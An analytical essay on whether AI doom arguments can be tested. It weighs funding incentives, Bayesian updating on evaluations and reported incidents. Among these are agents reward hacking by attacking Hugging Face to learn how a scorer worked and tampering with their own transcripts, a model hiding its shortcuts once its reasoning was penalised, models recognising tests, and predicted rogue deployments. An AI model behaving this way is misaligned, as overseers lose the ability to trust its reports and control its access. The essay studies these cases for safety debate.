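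A funding tie alone is a weak reason to dismiss an argument. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but the article's author criticises the field that Coefficient Giving funds, and people deserve more trust when they say something their backers might not like.

### Engineers have incentives too

If a financial interest discredits warnings about AI, it should discredit reassurances too. Huang accuses AI leaders of ulterior motives, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips AI companies need and would lose a lot of money in a slowdown. kache's stake is far smaller, but he writes code with commercial models, has planned a robot business and has named the salary that would get him to return to a large technology firm. Stricter rules on AI could make his work slower or more expensive.

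He has some status at stake too. A safety researcher may gain standing on LessWrong by finding a new way AI could go wrong, and an engineer with a large following may gain it on X by making fun of the researcher. That approval can influence what they say next, even if both are sincere.

The incentives of Anthropic's founders deserve closer scrutiny than kache's, because they have billions of dollars at stake in their judgment and can act on it, while he mostly posts. But people can also profit from reassuring others about AI, which weakens the usual accusation that people warn about it for money. Huang and Amodei both make more money if the AI boom continues, yet they disagree about whether the technology is dangerous.

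## Can doom claims be tested, and do demonstrations settle them?

The motives behind a warning don't show whether it is true, so a critic of doom arguments eventually has to address AI itself. A common shortcut is to call the arguments unfalsifiable, meaning no possible observation would count against them. In the posts that are easy to find, kache doesn't make this claim or demand that safety researchers first build a working demonstration of the danger.

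Two of his remarks come close to the subject, though. In October 2026 he joked that his alignment work was "aligning the model into being more capable". He has also said that he prefers rough experiments in reinforcement learning to scaling "laws", the formulas researchers fit to past training runs to predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. This preference suggests that he trusts experiments he can run more than extrapolations. He may well distrust forecasts of doom for that reason, but the same reason applies to forecasts that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous, so we can't infer his view on extinction from the preference.

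### The case that doom is unfalsifiable

A full version of the argument comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In its bluntest form, the argument is:

1. A claim that nothing could count against should not guide action.
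2. Doom claims are of this kind.
3. So people should ignore them.

The first premise is reasonable, because a prediction that fits every possible outcome gives nobody a reason to act. Barnett and colleagues wanted a theory that also made testable predictions about earlier systems, and said it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence. One reader objected on the EA Forum that they would accept only empirical evidence, but they had asked for less than that.

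The second premise is true of extinction itself, since nobody would be left to record the result. But doom arguments also predict earlier signs. If very capable systems with unintended aims tend to seek resources and resist correction, then weaker systems should sometimes try to get access nobody gave them, or hide what they have done. These signs should become more common as developers train models to pursue goals over longer periods. If years of careful testing found no such signs, the argument would be much weaker. Similarly, nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, but researchers can learn a good deal about whether civilisation would survive one from test explosions, burning cities and climate models.

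Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares won't count the early signs as evidence against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that someone could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office, who might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people have long experience of coworkers, almost none of whom are poisoners, and nobody has spent months rewarding the coworker for every act that looked kind.

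They do identify a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, however. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as just what the book's theory predicts. Anyone who counts such behaviour as evidence for a theory must also count its absence as at least weak evidence against the theory.

### How far a test should move an estimate

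In an example with invented numbers, an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is real. She thinks a model has a 50% chance of misbehaving in a certain test if the risk is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't.

Out of 100 imaginary worlds, the risk is real in 20, and the model misbehaves in 10 of those. It also misbehaves in 8 of the 80 worlds where the risk isn't real. If she sees misbehaviour, she is in one of these 18 worlds. The risk is real in 10 of them, so her estimate should rise to about 56%. If she sees none, she is in one of the other 82 worlds. The risk is real in 10 of those, so her estimate should fall to about 12%.

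Her estimate rises more after a bad result than it falls after a good one, which is legitimate because misbehaviour is the rarer result. But she can't justify raising it after a bad result without lowering it at all after a good one.

A test is less informative if a dangerous model can recognise it and behave. Suppose this cuts the chance of misbehaviour in a dangerous world from 50% to 20%. A clean result then lowers her estimate only from 20% to 18%. If a dangerous model would behave exactly like a safe one, the test can't change her estimate, and the charge of unfalsifiability is correct for that test. She would need other evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal workings.

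### What models have done so far

There was good news by late 2025. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", although he expected the difficult part to come later. In early 2024 he had named three ways in which a model could turn out badly misaligned, with a probability of catastrophe for each:

- Pretraining alone could produce a model with aims of its own (5–10%).
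- Further training by reinforcement could accidentally bring out a malicious character, from among the many that a model can imitate (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world could produce a planner that seeks power because power helps with its tasks (20–25%).

The first problem had not appeared after two years of bigger models, so he cut that figure to 1–5%. The second had appeared, but in forms that researchers could easily catch, because the models wrote out their bad intentions. He thought the third remained almost untested because companies still did little training of that kind. For example, training a model to run a business for profit over a long period would reward it for gathering money and influence.

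Others changed their views more. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. By contrast, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were often misaligned in everyday use, although Anthropic's own reports gave the impression that they were very well aligned.

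In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety group.

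OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their assignment. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, affecting about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

This looks a lot like the third step of the usual doom argument, because systems with an aim nobody intended sought access they hadn't been given and covered their tracks. But the investigators found no plan to harm people, and in the cases they saw, the tampering was meant to fool the scorer, not human overseers. Someone who thinks AI models merely cheat on tests, and that developers can fix this, would also have expected some of this behavior. If the incident was only twice as likely if the risk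 is real as if it isn't, the observer who started at 20% should go to about 33%, not 56%.

It does answer a question in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, which asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over the world when they never have before. The agents caused serious trouble while pursuing a test score, without any thought of taking over the world. The essay's other reassurance, that current models are bad at hiding their schemes, held up better. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so the investigators could read what they were trying to do.

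Developers can lose that advantage by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Anyone counting only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would have thought it was improving, because those fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

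According to the same Google report, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The sabotage result should lower an observer's estimate, but by less if she thinks the model could tell it was being tested. Hubinger had already seen signs that models were getting better at recognizing tests.

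OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for both sides. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the model, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, so a newer model isn't automatically better behaved. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing and held the model back, which counts against the doom argument's fourth step, that people will fail to stop a dangerous system.

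### Why capability does not show alignment

kache's joke treats alignment as if it were capability. Safety researchers keep the two apart, but for an engineer with a deadline they overlap, because a coding model that ignores instructions isn't much use. Barnett and colleagues make a serious point along these lines: OpenAI made its models far more obedient by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it. kache may believe something similar, or he may only be teasing safety teams whose work ends up improving the product.

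The overlap ends when a system can score better by doing something its developer doesn't want. As a harmless example, if kache rewarded his planned dandelion robot for each dandelion it pulled up, it might learn to leave the roots in the ground so that more would grow. A more capable robot would be better at this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very capable, and their skill at working together made the cheating worse.

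Even a spectacular success is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, points out that it did so with only today's alignment methods and without causing much harm. ("Prosaic" alignment means improving such methods rather than working out a new theory.) He hopes people will one day ask a successor to today's models to solve alignment itself, and then check the answer.

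The difficulty will be checking the AI's work. A computer can verify a proof line by line, so mathematicians can accept the result without trusting the AI that found it. Nobody has a comparable way to check a plan for controlling a system smarter than its makers. According to the Redwood Research post, models seem to barely try on tasks whose results are very hard to check, which is a bad sign for using them to devise such plans. Halberstadt himself doubts that current methods would carry over to a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement.

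### What it costs to wait for a demonstration

Engineers are right to ask for demonstrations. People have often guessed wrong about how neural networks would behave, and a working example makes a vague worry specific. Many safety researchers agree, and they build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, to study the problem and test remedies. Hubinger thinks this work is critical for persuading outsiders that the hard problems are real.

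Doom claims are hard to test when a critic will accept only the final harm as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but those methods must work the first time on an AI that can. Barnett and colleagues reply that no sharp line separates the two stages. Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to just switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes.

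The Hugging Face attack supports them to some extent, since it was a serious failure that humanity survived and could study. But nobody could investigate a failure that killed everyone, as investigators do after a plane crash, and survivable failures help only if the warnings stay visible and the lessons still apply to stronger systems. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, fears that they may not. The agents she studied weren't trying hard to fool people, but future ones might. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

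Cotra also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That distance can't be measured, so the comparison mainly shows how alarmed she was. Her point about waiting is better. Acting only after a decisive demonstration amounts to never acting if that demonstration is the catastrophe itself.

This reasoning has a limit, because people could use it to defend precautions against any imagined disaster that is supposed to arrive without warning. The response should depend on the evidence for the danger and on how burdensome the precaution is. A moderate chance of serious harm is enough to justify letting outside investigators examine an incident, since that imposes little burden, but a worldwide halt to AI development would impose a very large one and needs a much stronger case.

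### What would change their minds?

Safety advocates don't always say what evidence would count against their theory. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to predict that language models would be so easy to make friendly, then insisting that their theory had allowed for it all along. A theory can still be right after a surprising result, but its defenders lose credibility if they never name a result that would weaken it. The hypothesis that a model is hiding its real aims is worth testing, but it becomes an excuse if people use it to dismiss every good result.

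The charge is much less fair to the field as a whole. Hubinger published probabilities and lowered one when the evidence went against it, and Dalrymple made a far bigger cut. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, Cotra listed five things she had previously got wrong about it. In late August 2026, she predicted that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of themselves that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Researchers could test that ability in a simulated company by the end of February 2027.

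A fair test of hidden aims is harder to design, but researchers could base one on model organisms. They would plant secret aims in some models and see whether colleagues who study the models' internal workings can find them. If those colleagues reliably found the planted aims but found none in models trained on long business tasks, people who fear the third of Hubinger's routes should worry less. Critics should worry more if the colleagues found aims that nobody had planted.

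Critics should also say what would change their minds, because the claim that superintelligent AI will be safe is as hard to test in advance as the claim that it will kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, and they mention reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. By that standard, they should now take seriously the risk that large groups of agents will deceive their evaluators and break into other companies' computers. In his easily found posts, kache doesn't say what would change his mind.
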